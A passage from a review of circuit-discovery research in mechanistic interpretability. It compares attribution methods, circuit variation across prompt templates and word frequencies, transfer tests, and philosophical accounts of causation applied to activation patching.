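Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and from 1 to 10 in the second. The gradient is 2 during the first step and 0 during the second, so the whole change adds 2 to the metric. CEAP multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient and gives the correct value, 2 × 1 + 0 × 9 = 2. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 10 by the average gradient of 1 and gives 10, so it could select an edge like this over one that matters more.

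The study proves that if the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches in the order of their true patching effects. EAP-IG does not always do so. A transformer is not a simple sum of branches, because later components transform what earlier ones write, so the proof supports CEAP but does not guarantee the right order in a real model.

The study tested CEAP on two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia, up to 2.8 billion parameters, using four samples of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000 for each task. CEAP's gain was in stability. Its circuits agreed across samples at least about as well as EAP-IG's, but were not consistently more faithful.

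The study made this comparison separately for each template. A more accurate score makes the estimated circuit for one template more stable, but the model may still use different edges for another template.

### Two groups within one task

*Demystifying Variance* then compared templates directly. It used 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts for GPT-2 small, built on frames such as "The [noun] from the [plural noun]" and "The [plural noun] said the [noun]". It scored every edge separately for each prompt with CEAP instead of averaging. It chose a circuit size at which the average unfaithfulness over the prompts fell below 0.2, and found a circuit of that size for each prompt.

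These circuits fell into two groups that matched the templates. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially, while circuits in different groups shared almost no edges. A separate comparison of the edge rankings for each prompt, which covered all edges and not just those in the circuits, gave the same two groups.

The study reports that the circuits for IOI and Greater-Than also differ by template, and that the same holds in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The evidence is weaker for IOI in GPT-2 small, where average unfaithfulness was still above 0.2 even though the circuits had 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the graph. It is also weaker for Greater-Than, because the study lists only one template for that task, so it is unclear which templates it compared.

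Where the original and corrupted prompts differ may explain part of the split. One agreement prompt in the study is "The senators like to watch television shows and", whose corrupted version begins "The senator likes". The words that indicate number come early, so attention heads have to carry that information to the final token. Another prompt is "The teachers the parent", whose corrupted version ends in "parents". The noun that changes is already the final word, so no head needs to carry its number there.

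The circuits for these two prompts had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, which means they shared about 164 edges. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 17. If the position of the changed word separates the groups, the templates differ in the problem the model has to solve as well as in their wording, although both problems are labeled "subject-verb agreement".

*Demystifying Variance* cites Méloux and colleagues as finding dramatically different circuits under paraphrase, which is hard to reconcile with their average index of 0.80. Both results can be right, because Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing edges. A circuit chosen this way can be stable even when the circuits for individual prompts differ widely. In the made-up example above, every equal mixture of templates A and B would return P and R, so the circuit would be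 perfectly stable even though the two templates have no edges in common.

The effect of rewording also depends on what changes. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines prompts that ask a model to rate text, using Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Rewording the instruction changed the circuits about as much as resampling the data did. On one task in Qwen, 200-edge circuits from the original and reworded prompts had an overlap index of 0.75, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for circuits from two halves of the data. Renaming the field labels in the prompt lowered the overlap by a further 0.10 to 0.25. These results, from models far larger than GPT-2 small, are some evidence that a change of wording does not always produce a new circuit.

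Circuits can also change gradually instead of falling into groups. Rai and colleagues varied which of eight objects an entity-binding prompt asked about. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list had indices of 0.60 to 0.76, and the index fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and eighth positions. Dividing such prompts into a few families would impose boundaries that may not exist in the model.

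### Sparse weights did not clearly help

A model with few connections might have to reuse the same ones for every template. *Demystifying Variance* tested this on small models that Gao and colleagues had trained to write Python with most weights fixed at zero. Earlier work had found that such training makes circuits smaller.

One task was to close a string with the matching quotation mark. The other was to predict what follows "else" or "elif" in a conditional statement. The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits for prompts from different templates. Each circuit contains about 5.2% of the edges.

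| Model | Quotation marks | Else and elif |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The fairest comparison is between the dense model and the sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights, because their test losses were the closest. The sparse model's templates shared a smaller proportion of edges than the dense model's on one task and the same proportion on the other.

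Among the sparse models, overlap rose as the number of nonzero weights fell. But the overlap between circuits for the two different tasks rose about as much as the overlap between templates for quotation marks. The model may have had fewer edges to choose from and used each for more purposes. The study does not establish how much of the increase reflects a more unified algorithm.

### Tracing one prompt at a time

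The comparisons so far depend on corrupted prompts, which can themselves change which edges appear. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid this with a method called ACC++, which needs no patching and only one run of the model. It asks why each attention head attends where it does:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens, one of which attends to the other.
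2. Split the residual stream at one of the tokens into the outputs of the earlier components.
3. Split each output further, along the directions that the head's query and key weights compare.
4. Remove the pieces that contribute most to the attention, one at a time, and recalculate the attention until it falls below a threshold.

The removed pieces are the signals that caused the head to attend there. ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the answer and repeats these steps, working backwards through the model. It does not trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, so its circuits are incomplete in a different way from the circuits that patching finds.

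Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to trace circuits on IOI prompts with 15 wordings and two name orders, then grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two distinct families, one for prompts that name the indirect object first ("Mary and John ... John") and one for prompts that name the subject first ("John and Mary ... John"). Wording produced no clear subgroups. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller families that corresponded to wording. ACC++ uses no corrupted prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt cannot have produced these families.

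The two families in GPT-2 small share many signals but differ in which ones reach name mover 9.9. When the subject comes first, four heads mark the indirect object with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and 9.9 attends to the marked name. When the indirect object comes first, it isn't the second item, and 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel and repeated structure. These labels are only suggestive, since about 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a label that fitted the contexts where the signal was strong significantly better than it fitted random contexts.

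Franco and colleagues interpret this as two upstream mechanisms that feed one head. Part of the difference might instead be a single mechanism carrying opposite values, since swapping the first two names inverts the S-inhibition heads' position signal. Consistent with this, the summarised inputs to head 9.9 point in roughly opposite directions in the two families. We can't tell from overlap alone whether circuits with different edges compute different things.

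The choice of unit also affects these comparisons. Franco and colleagues count a connection as shared only if it also uses the same direction, which is a stricter test than comparing edges. In the multilingual model mGPT, they found that IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese reused many of the same components, but some of the signals depended on the language. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a much looser comparison from earlier work on GPT-2 Medium, in which IOI and a task about coloured objects shared about 78% of their most important heads. A comparison of heads can therefore show more overlap between two tasks than a comparison of edges shows between two templates for one task.

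### One circuit or many

Some researchers have responded to this variation by describing circuits for smaller sets of prompts instead of a single circuit for the whole task. Franco and colleagues choose one representative circuit for each family, the one with the smallest average distance from the others.

Rai and colleagues group prompts by edge scores before searching for one circuit per group. On a mixture of IOI and repeated-sequence prompts in GPT-2 small, this gave seven groups, none of which mixed the two tasks. Within a single task, the method separated seven pairs of variants that had been clearly different in other tests. For the remaining pairs, its groups were not consistently more structured than random ones.

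Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic published in 2025, also describe one prompt at a time. They trace the computation through learned features in a replacement model trained to imitate parts of the original. Describing a single prompt avoids averaging over templates, but the graph partly describes the replacement model. Franco and colleagues cite work reporting that methods based on learned features have stability problems and that different sets of features can fit the same model.

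Scores from a single prompt are also noisier because they aren't averaged over many prompts. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that EAP-IG sometimes fails to find a faithful circuit for a prompt but finds small, faithful ones when it scores the edges on paraphrases of that prompt. Some of the difference between two prompts' circuits must therefore come from errors in the scores. To attribute a difference to the templates, a researcher has to compare it with the differences between prompts from the same template, as *Demystifying Variance* does.

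*Demystifying Variance* concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find. A task can have an unlimited number of templates, so no search can cover them all, and an intervention based on the known templates may fail on a new one.

But even an unlimited number of templates could share a limited number of circuits. The agreement prompts in GPT-2 small came from many templates and fell into two groups, and 15 wordings of IOI added no clear families beyond the two name orders. If most tasks were like this, researchers could list the few circuits involved. The results in Pythia-160M give more support to the pessimistic view, because varying the wording did produce more families. Whether such a list is feasible depends on how quickly new families appear as researchers add templates, and a handful of tasks in small models is too little evidence to estimate that rate.

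The study also suggests defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Every task would then have one circuit by definition, so finding a single circuit for a task would not be a discovery about the model. The definition is informative only if researchers can predict which prompts share a circuit before searching for it, and the study acknowledges that they have no principled way to do this yet.

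## Testing a circuit on inputs it was not found on

Circuits found on two sets of prompts can differ because the model solves the two sets in different ways, or because it has several routes to the same answer and the search happened to keep a different one each time. Comparing the circuits' edges can't distinguish these cases, but a transfer test can help. The researcher takes a circuit found on one set of prompts, runs the model on the other set while ablating everything outside the circuit, and checks whether the behaviour survives.

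In the earlier made-up example, a search returned edges P and Q for template A, and R and S for template B, because each pair worked on only one template. The search could return the same edges for a second model in which either pair is enough on both templates, because small differences between the prompts could determine which pair it deletes.

| Model | Jaccard index of the two circuits | Circuit P, Q on template B | Explanation |
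|---|---|---|---|
| Separate routes | 0 | Fails | Each template has its own mechanism |
| Redundant routes | 0 | Works | Both routes serve both templates |

A circuit that passes on new prompts contains enough of the model to handle them, but its edges may not carry the same information as they did on the original prompts. Larger circuits are also more likely to pass, since the whole model always does. A failure counts against the circuit only if the full model can still do the task on the new prompts. Even then, the researcher needs to compare the circuit with one found on the new prompts, because those prompts may be harder.

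### Rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses transfer tests to check whether models copy rare words differently from common ones. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractor words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target, whichever words fill the prompt. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five words with random ones, so the final words no longer match those before the target.

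The study sorted words by their frequency in The Pile, the Pythia models' training text, into four bands of 703 lowercase words each, with the same mix of word lengths in every band. A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each condition, the study drew three samples of words and generated new prompts from each. It then ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Each model had one deletion threshold, chosen on the control condition, so differences between bands could not come from different thresholds.

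The four larger models copied the right word on at least 92.9% of prompts in every frequency band. The smallest model did so on only 30.1% of prompts in the rarest band and 67.0% in the most common, so its circuits are harder to interpret.

| Parameters | Jaccard index within a band | Jaccard index between bands | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
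| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

The gap is statistically significant in every model, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC keeps. But the gap is only 8 to 55 edges in circuits of 400 to 3,600 edges. Two circuits from the same band differ almost as much as two from different bands.

In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. In the largest model, circuits kept 3.2% of the edges for the rarest band of words and 2.5% for the most common. A researcher looking only at the circuit diagrams might conclude that rare words require extra mechanisms.

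To test this, the study started from a core of edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. It added the edges specific to one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. The measure of transfer is

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the edges' own band.

A value of 1 means that the edges help every band equally, and a value near 0 means that they help only their own.

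| Parameters | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
| 160 million | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| 410 million | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03. The circuits look specialised, but the edges that distinguish them help all bands about equally. The study's term for this mismatch is "phantom specialisation".

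These ratios are hard to interpret because it is unclear which edges the experiment added to the core. The study defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, and reports that adding them to the core closes the whole gap between the core and the full circuit in every model. It also reports that edges shared by at least three conditions close this gap, and that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing more. These results can both be true if either set of edges is enough. But if the experiment added every edge outside the core, many of those edges would belong to several bands' circuits, so it would be unsurprising that they help several bands.

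Tests of whole circuits avoid this uncertainty. On average, a circuit was only 2 or 3 percentage points more accurate on its own band than on the others. In the largest model, however, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer ones. The study attributes this difference to circuit size, because the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. A circuit found on common words can therefore leave out edges that matter for rare words, even if the model copies both in the same way.

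### The shared core and the remaining advantage

Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions is too strict in larger models. The strict core recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding edges that appear in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models. This broader core is the best evidence that the bands share most of the edges they need.

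Most edges outside the core were artifacts of the search. Between 87% and 93% of band-specific edges appeared in only one of the three samples from their band, compared with 8% to 19% of edges in the strict core. Circuits from different samples of the same band also worked on each other's prompts. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three samples, but the circuits were about as accurate on another sample's prompts as on their own. The study recommends running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

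A circuit still has a small accuracy advantage on its own band, between 0.016 and 0.029, which is statistically significant in every model. The study attributes this advantage to resampling because it disappears under zero ablation. But the three largest models hardly worked under zero ablation, where the added edges gained at most 0.004 on any band, so there was almost no effect to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in these models was larger, between 0.048 and 0.069, but not statistically significant. A weak form of specialisation therefore remains possible.

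The study also found no strong specialisation when it repeated the comparison with a second search method, EAP-IG, which selected substantially different edges from ACDC. The largest own-band advantage was 4.6 percentage points. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as the ACDC circuits recovered little of the model's accuracy, but there was still no strong specialisation when the study enlarged them until they recovered at least half.

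### Swapping internal states between bands

The study also tested the full model, without circuits. It took two prompts from different bands and copied the residual stream at the final token from one into the other. It counted how often the model output the target word of the prompt that supplied the activation. In the four larger models, this happened at least 94% of the time at the best layer. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

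The test shows that the bands represent the answer in the same form, but not that they compute it in the same way. The best layer was the last one in three of the five models, and it was in the final quarter of the network in the other two. By then, the residual stream at the final token holds most of the answer, so copying it would change the output even if the model had computed the two answers in different ways.

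The model's prediction settled in later layers for rare words than for common words. The study measured this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream after each layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. The prediction settled 78% to 90% of the way through the network for rare words and 61% to 72% of the way through for common words. The study did not determine why, though late MLP layers contributed slightly more for rare words.

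### Would the tests notice a real difference?

A failure to find specialisation means little if the tests could not have detected it. The study therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt was a cue for which rule to use. With one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the final word and output the word that followed it. With the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and output the final word's partner from a memorised table. Two prompts could differ only in the cue and have different answers.

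Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not recall of the memorised table, and ablating the MLP layers had the opposite effect. These six therefore had separate mechanisms for the two rules, which the study established before searching for circuits.

The same search and transfer tests then separated the two rules in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, compared with the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help under the other rule, with a transfer efficiency of −0.056.

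This control shows that the method does not find every pair of circuits equivalent. But attention heads and MLP layers had very distinct roles in these models. If a pretrained model relied only a little more on certain heads for rare words, the difference would be much harder to detect. The study estimates that its copying test could reliably detect an own-band advantage only if it were at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

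### The agreement task and its limits

The study repeated the main comparisons on subject-verb agreement. The model had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. The study could match word lengths across only three frequency bands. Transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99%, and edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. The average own-band advantage was at most 0.019 and was statistically significant only in the 410-million-parameter model.

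However, circuits from different frequency bands overlapped about as much as circuits from different samples of the same band, and in one model they overlapped more. Frequency therefore made little difference to circuit structure in the agreement task. The result confirms that circuits can vary between samples and still work on each other's prompts, but it is a weak replication of the idea that frequency changes structure without changing function. The larger circuits for rare words did not recur either.

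All the pretrained models belong to one family, and the largest has 1.4 billion parameters. The study varied only word frequency. It did not account for token positions or features within components, and it did not search for circuits on prompts that include worked examples.

### Word frequency and sentence form

These results are compatible with *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, which found two groups of agreement templates whose circuits shared almost no edges. The frequency experiment changed only the words of the prompt, while the template comparison changed its form. A different mechanism is more plausible when the form changes, because that can change where the model gets the information and how far it has to move it.

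The overlap was also far lower between the template groups than between the frequency bands. This makes separate mechanisms more likely but doesn't establish them, because redundant routes can also produce circuits with no shared edges. A transfer test would give better evidence. If each group's circuit worked on its own prompts but failed on the other group's, while the full model succeeded on both, the separation would be unlikely to be an accident of the search.

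*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests one small change of form in the 160-million-parameter model by removing the ten distractor words from the copying prompts. The circuit found with distractors was right on 88.9% of the shorter prompts, and the circuit found without them was right on 80.4% of the longer ones. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.539. Shortening a list of random words is a much milder change than rearranging a sentence, so we can't infer from these results what would happen with the agreement templates.

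### Ordinary prompts on which circuits fail

A circuit can also fail on prompts from the task it was meant to explain. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. For each task, they sampled 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and paired every clean prompt with every corrupted one. They ablated the edges outside the circuit by resampling and measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's.

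| Circuit | Mean KL divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstrings | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The IOI prompts on which the circuit did worst often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso hypothesize that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but respond to such objects. The dataset contained only eight objects, so the circuit may also do badly on others.

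For docstrings, seven of the ten worst cases used the same corrupted prompt, a function with an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt did not contain it. The word must have come through activations outside the circuit, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The failure shows that those activations can strongly influence the answer, but not that the circuit would make the same mistake with a more neutral replacement.

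The Greater-Than circuit was more robust. Even in its ten worst cases, its top answer matched the model's. These cases paired a clean prompt whose year ended in a high number, such as 94, with a corrupted prompt whose year ended in 01. Only five two-digit endings are later than 94, but 98 are later than 01. If the model spread its probability evenly over the valid endings, a circuit that answered as if the year ended in 01 would have a KL divergence of log(98/5), or about 3. The high KL divergence in these cases is therefore partly due to the choice of prompts.

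The IOI circuit's mean KL divergence was also high, at 5.15. With natural logarithms, this implies that the circuit typically gives the words the model favours about 1/170 of the probability the model gives them. The way uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combined prompts probably explains part of this. In the original IOI dataset, each clean prompt and its corrupted counterpart differed only in their names. In their experiment, the two prompts could also have different places and objects, so components that handle those words supplied the wrong information. The IOI circuit was supposed to explain the choice of name, but KL divergence also penalises errors in the probabilities of other words.

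Testing the worst case requires many prompts, because a small sample can easily miss rare failures. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough to be 95% confident that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. Their million combinations are not independent, because each prompt occurs in 1,000 of them. Counting them as 1,000 samples lowers the confidence to about 93%. The guarantee also covers only the kind of prompt sampled, so it does not apply to prompts with an object that never appears in the dataset.

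### An agreement circuit in new sentences

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested a much smaller circuit on a wider range of sentences. They studied subject-verb agreement in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using pairs such as "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are". Their circuit has ten MLP neurons at the subject, one attention head (13.7) that carries the subject's number to the final token, and eight neurons at that token that raise or lower the logits of the verb forms. They chose these parts using both automatic scoring and manual judgement.

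The log probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one averaged 3.48 in the intact model. Replacing the circuit's activations with their means reduced this difference to 0.76. The 78% loss is the paper's measure of the circuit's necessity. Replacing the activations with those from the paired sentence, whose subject has the opposite grammatical number, moved the difference to −2.29. Changing the sentence itself would have moved it to −3.48, so the patch achieved 83% of the full change. This percentage is the paper's measure of the circuit's sufficiency.

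The circuit worked nearly as well on most other kinds of sentence:

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase after the subject (used to find the circuit) | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause after the subject | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause after the subject | 76% | 80% |
| No distractor | 67% | 78% |
| Natural sentences from WikiText | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked with new subjects (82% sufficiency) and new verbs (85%). The result for natural sentences is encouraging but covers only 80 prompts. Many of these, such as "The budget of the film is", have the same form as the sentences used to find the circuit, so they test new vocabulary more than new grammar.

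Yao and colleagues also took the circuit's activations from one kind of sentence and put them into another kind whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. Sufficiency was 85% to 93% when the activations came from the three kinds of sentence with a distractor and went into sentences without one, but only 53% to 59% in the other direction.

The model may rely more on routes outside the circuit for sentences without a distractor. The intact model preferred the right verb most strongly on these sentences, by 6.49, but ablating the circuit removed a smaller share of that preference than on any other kind. If some of the information about grammatical number passes outside the circuit, the circuit's activations from these sentences would contain less of the information required to choose the verb in the other sentences. Yao and colleagues had only 32 pairs of this kind, so the exact percentages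 are uncertain.

The circuit failed most clearly when an adverb was added after the second noun, which reduced its sufficiency to 42%. The intact model still predicted the right verb, with an average difference of 3.70. A successful patch would have reversed the model's preference, but the average difference after the patch was 0.56, so the model still favored the original verb on average. Five other changes, including added adjectives, opening phrases and a longer distractor, left sufficiency between 81% and 88%.

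Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit's final neurons may work only when the verb directly follows a noun phrase. If so, the first part of the circuit could still carry the subject's number in other sentences, while different neurons used it to produce the verb. One could test this by keeping the subject neurons and the attention head and searching for new neurons at the final token. If the search succeeded, the circuit's failure on sentences with adverbs would show that its last step depends on the sentence, not that the model has an entirely separate mechanism for them.

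These results are relevant to the two template groups in *Demystifying Variance*. In a larger model, one small circuit influences agreement across several sentence forms, which is hard to reconcile with every template needing its own circuit. Transfer was weakest when it involved sentences with no distractor, where information about grammatical number may not have to move as far, as in the agreement prompts that change the final noun. But the studies used different models and units, and a circuit that influences the answer in many sentences may not be the whole circuit for any of them.

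### Does reuse predict generalisation?

A model may reuse a circuit because the same ability carries over to a new kind of problem. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which one circuit supports different behaviours. In one of them, Nainani and colleagues (2024) tested the IOI circuit on variants with repeated names. Such variants are a demanding test of what researchers think the circuit does. In "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary was tired, so John gave the bag to", both names occur twice. An algorithm that discards every repeated name would have no name left to output, so a circuit that still produced "Mary" would have to be doing something more flexible.

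Sun used a related idea to predict a model's accuracy on whole types of arithmetic problem. He varied the structure of problems written in digits, measured how stable the model's circuit was across the types, and found that stability predicted how well the model generalised.

De Varda and colleagues instead varied the format of the same problems, giving 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, they used attribution patching to find the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most at the end of the prompt. The corrupted version of "44 + 22 =" was "44 − 22 =". Their metric compared the model's own answers to the two problems, right or wrong, because a metric based on the correct answer might find neurons that the model does not rely on.

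| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard index with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | 1 | Not applicable |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An index of 0.145 is well above the value of about 0.005 expected for two random selections of 1% of the neurons. In English, the two circuits share roughly a quarter of their neurons. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate in English and Spanish, although the sample was only 13 models.

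The relationship also held for individual problems. For each verbal problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the digit circuit. Higher totals went with correct answers in most models, with median correlations of 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. Models almost always failed on problems with low totals, and did better but still often failed on those with high totals.

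The digit circuit's neurons were also denoised directly, to check that these correlations did not come from the linear approximation in attribution patching. The patch restored more of the original preference on problems that the model answered correctly. This correlation between restoration and correctness was positive in 35 of 38 model-format combinations, significant in 32, and much stronger than for random neurons.

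In the word-frequency experiment, by contrast, overlap and transfer were almost unrelated within each model. The larger Pythia models could copy words in every band, so there was little variation in success for overlap to predict. The models often failed at arithmetic, where low overlap may mean that the model never started the computation that works for digits. Low overlap between two successful copying circuits may mean only that the search kept different edges.

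Low overlap between circuits could also result from the model's errors, since a circuit found on Italian prompts mostly reflects how a model produces wrong answers. De Varda and colleagues addressed this in Llama 3.1 8B by choosing problems so that the model answered 80% correctly in every format. Each format's circuit then predicted correct answers in every other format, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. A circuit found only on digit problems that the model got wrong had little predictive value.

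In the same model, one simpler predictor, the entropy of the next-token distribution (a measure of the model's uncertainty), explained about as much variation as the circuit score in English and considerably more in Spanish and Italian. The circuit score still added some information. The comparison did not include the number of digits or terms in a problem, so some of the remaining relationship might exist because easier problems produce both higher circuit scores and more right answers.

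De Varda and colleagues' results show that models tend to succeed on verbal problems when the digit circuit's neurons have more influence on the answer. They patched these neurons but did not ablate everything outside them, so the results do not show that the digit circuit alone could solve those problems.

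## What a patching result says about the model's mechanism

A patching experiment measures how a particular intervention changes a model's output on particular prompts. Researchers usually want to draw a broader conclusion, such as how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. To do so, they have to make four claims, each stronger than the one before.

| Claim | What it adds | Evidence that would support it |
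|---|---|---|
| These components matter for this contrast, metric, unit and dataset | Little beyond the measurement, if the prompts are a fair sample | The effect recurs on new samples of prompts |
| They form a circuit that reproduces the behaviour there | The components are sufficient together | High faithfulness with everything outside the circuit ablated, compared with a baseline, and small errors on single prompts |
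| The model uses this circuit for the task | The intact model relies on these components | The behaviour fails without the circuit, the patched values also occur in ordinary runs, and no rival circuit does as well |
| This is the model's mechanism | The circuit carries out a known algorithm, and not only on the tested prompts | Correct predictions about changes to each part and about new kinds of input |

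Showing that a circuit can reproduce a behaviour can be weak evidence that the circuit is the model's whole mechanism. If a model has two redundant routes, a circuit made of either one reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but the intact model runs both. Ablating one route doesn't show whether the intact model uses it, because the other route preserves the behaviour.

The claim about the mechanism must also specify an algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide a mechanistic explanation into what the network computes and where. A circuit alone gives only the location. An explanation also doesn't have to be a circuit. Barez and colleagues point to work from the 1990s that described recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, as machines that move between a limited number of states.

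### A component that matters under one contrast only

In the made-up model with a logit difference of 2p + t, the head that carried the position signal had an effect of 1 when the corrupted prompt flipped position and 0 when it flipped only identity. Whether this head counts as a cause of the answer depends on how we define a cause, and philosophers of science have several accounts of causation that fit patching well.

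Jonathan Schaffer holds that a causal claim has four parts. In the definition that Weber and De Bal quote, "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*", where C* and E* are sets of alternatives. Patching supplies all four parts. The clean activation is c, the corrupted activation supplies C*, and the logit difference makes "Mary" e and "John" E*. In the made-up model, a position signal of +1 rather than −1 causes "Mary" rather than "John". If the corrupted prompt flips only identity, the head carries +1 in both runs, so C* has no alternative in it and the null result is no evidence against the head.

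Schaffer's scheme also covers some cases where metrics give different results. A head that raises the logit of every name helps cause "Mary" rather than "the", but not "Mary" rather than "John".

*Causation and contrast classes* also argues that a contrastive claim is well defined only if all or none of the alternatives in C* are related to E* in the right way. Experimenters can easily violate this condition by averaging over corrupted prompts. If half of the corrupted prompts in the made-up model flip position and half flip identity, restoring the position head raises the logit difference by 4 on one half and by 0 on the other, so the average increase of 2 doesn't match the effect on either kind of prompt.

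The more traditional view is that causation relates just two events, whatever contrasts people have in mind. This dispute matters little for patching, because the experimenter has to choose both contrasts either way.

James Woodward instead counts X as causally relevant to Y if one can change Y by intervening on X, provided the intervention doesn't also affect Y by another route. This is how Craver, Glennan and Povich summarise his view in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. On this account, one successful contrast is enough to make the position head relevant. The identity contrast doesn't count against it, because replacing +1 with +1 isn't a change.

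According to Woodward, an explanation should describe an invariant relationship rather than just a single effect. An invariant relationship continues to hold under some range of interventions, though the range can be limited and there can be exceptions. In the made-up model, flipping position changes the logit difference by 4 whatever the identity signal is. If the formula were 2pt instead, flipping position would lower the logit difference by 4 when t is +1 and raise it by 4 when t is −1, so no single number would describe what the head does.

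By this standard, the formula Wang and colleagues fitted to the S-inhibition heads is better evidence than any one of their patches, because it describes six combinations of position and identity signals with a small error.

Craver and colleagues ask a different question, which is when a part belongs to a mechanism. Their example is a roundworm that backs up when something touches its head. To show that a particular neuron is part of the mechanism, they combine three experiments, each of which has a rough counterpart in a transformer:

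| Experiment on the worm | Expected result | Counterpart in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Silence the neuron, then touch the worm | The worm doesn't back up | Noise a component in a clean run |
| Stimulate the neuron directly | The worm backs up | Denoise a component in a corrupted run |
| Touch the worm and record from the neuron | The neuron responds | Compare the component's activations in the clean and corrupted runs |

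They also require the activity that the experimenter produces or blocks to be of the same kind as the activity that occurs when the worm responds to a touch, and in an overlapping range. For example, extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but touching the worm never does, so we can't learn how the worm backs up from the neuron's death.

This matching condition gives a clear reason to distrust some patches. In the copying network that Makelov and colleagues built, the successful patch fails the condition because it sets a dormant unit to 2, and that unit is 0 in every ordinary run. Zero ablation and Gaussian noise can also fail it if they produce activations that never occur on text.

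The position head passes all three tests under the position contrast. Craver and colleagues would add that a mechanism is always a mechanism for something, such as the worm's mechanism for backing up. The position head likewise belongs to the mechanism that responds to the order of the names, and it can be irrelevant to another behaviour of the same model. Passing the three tests is sufficient but not necessary for being part of a mechanism, because a component with a backup may fail the silencing test and still contribute to the behaviour.

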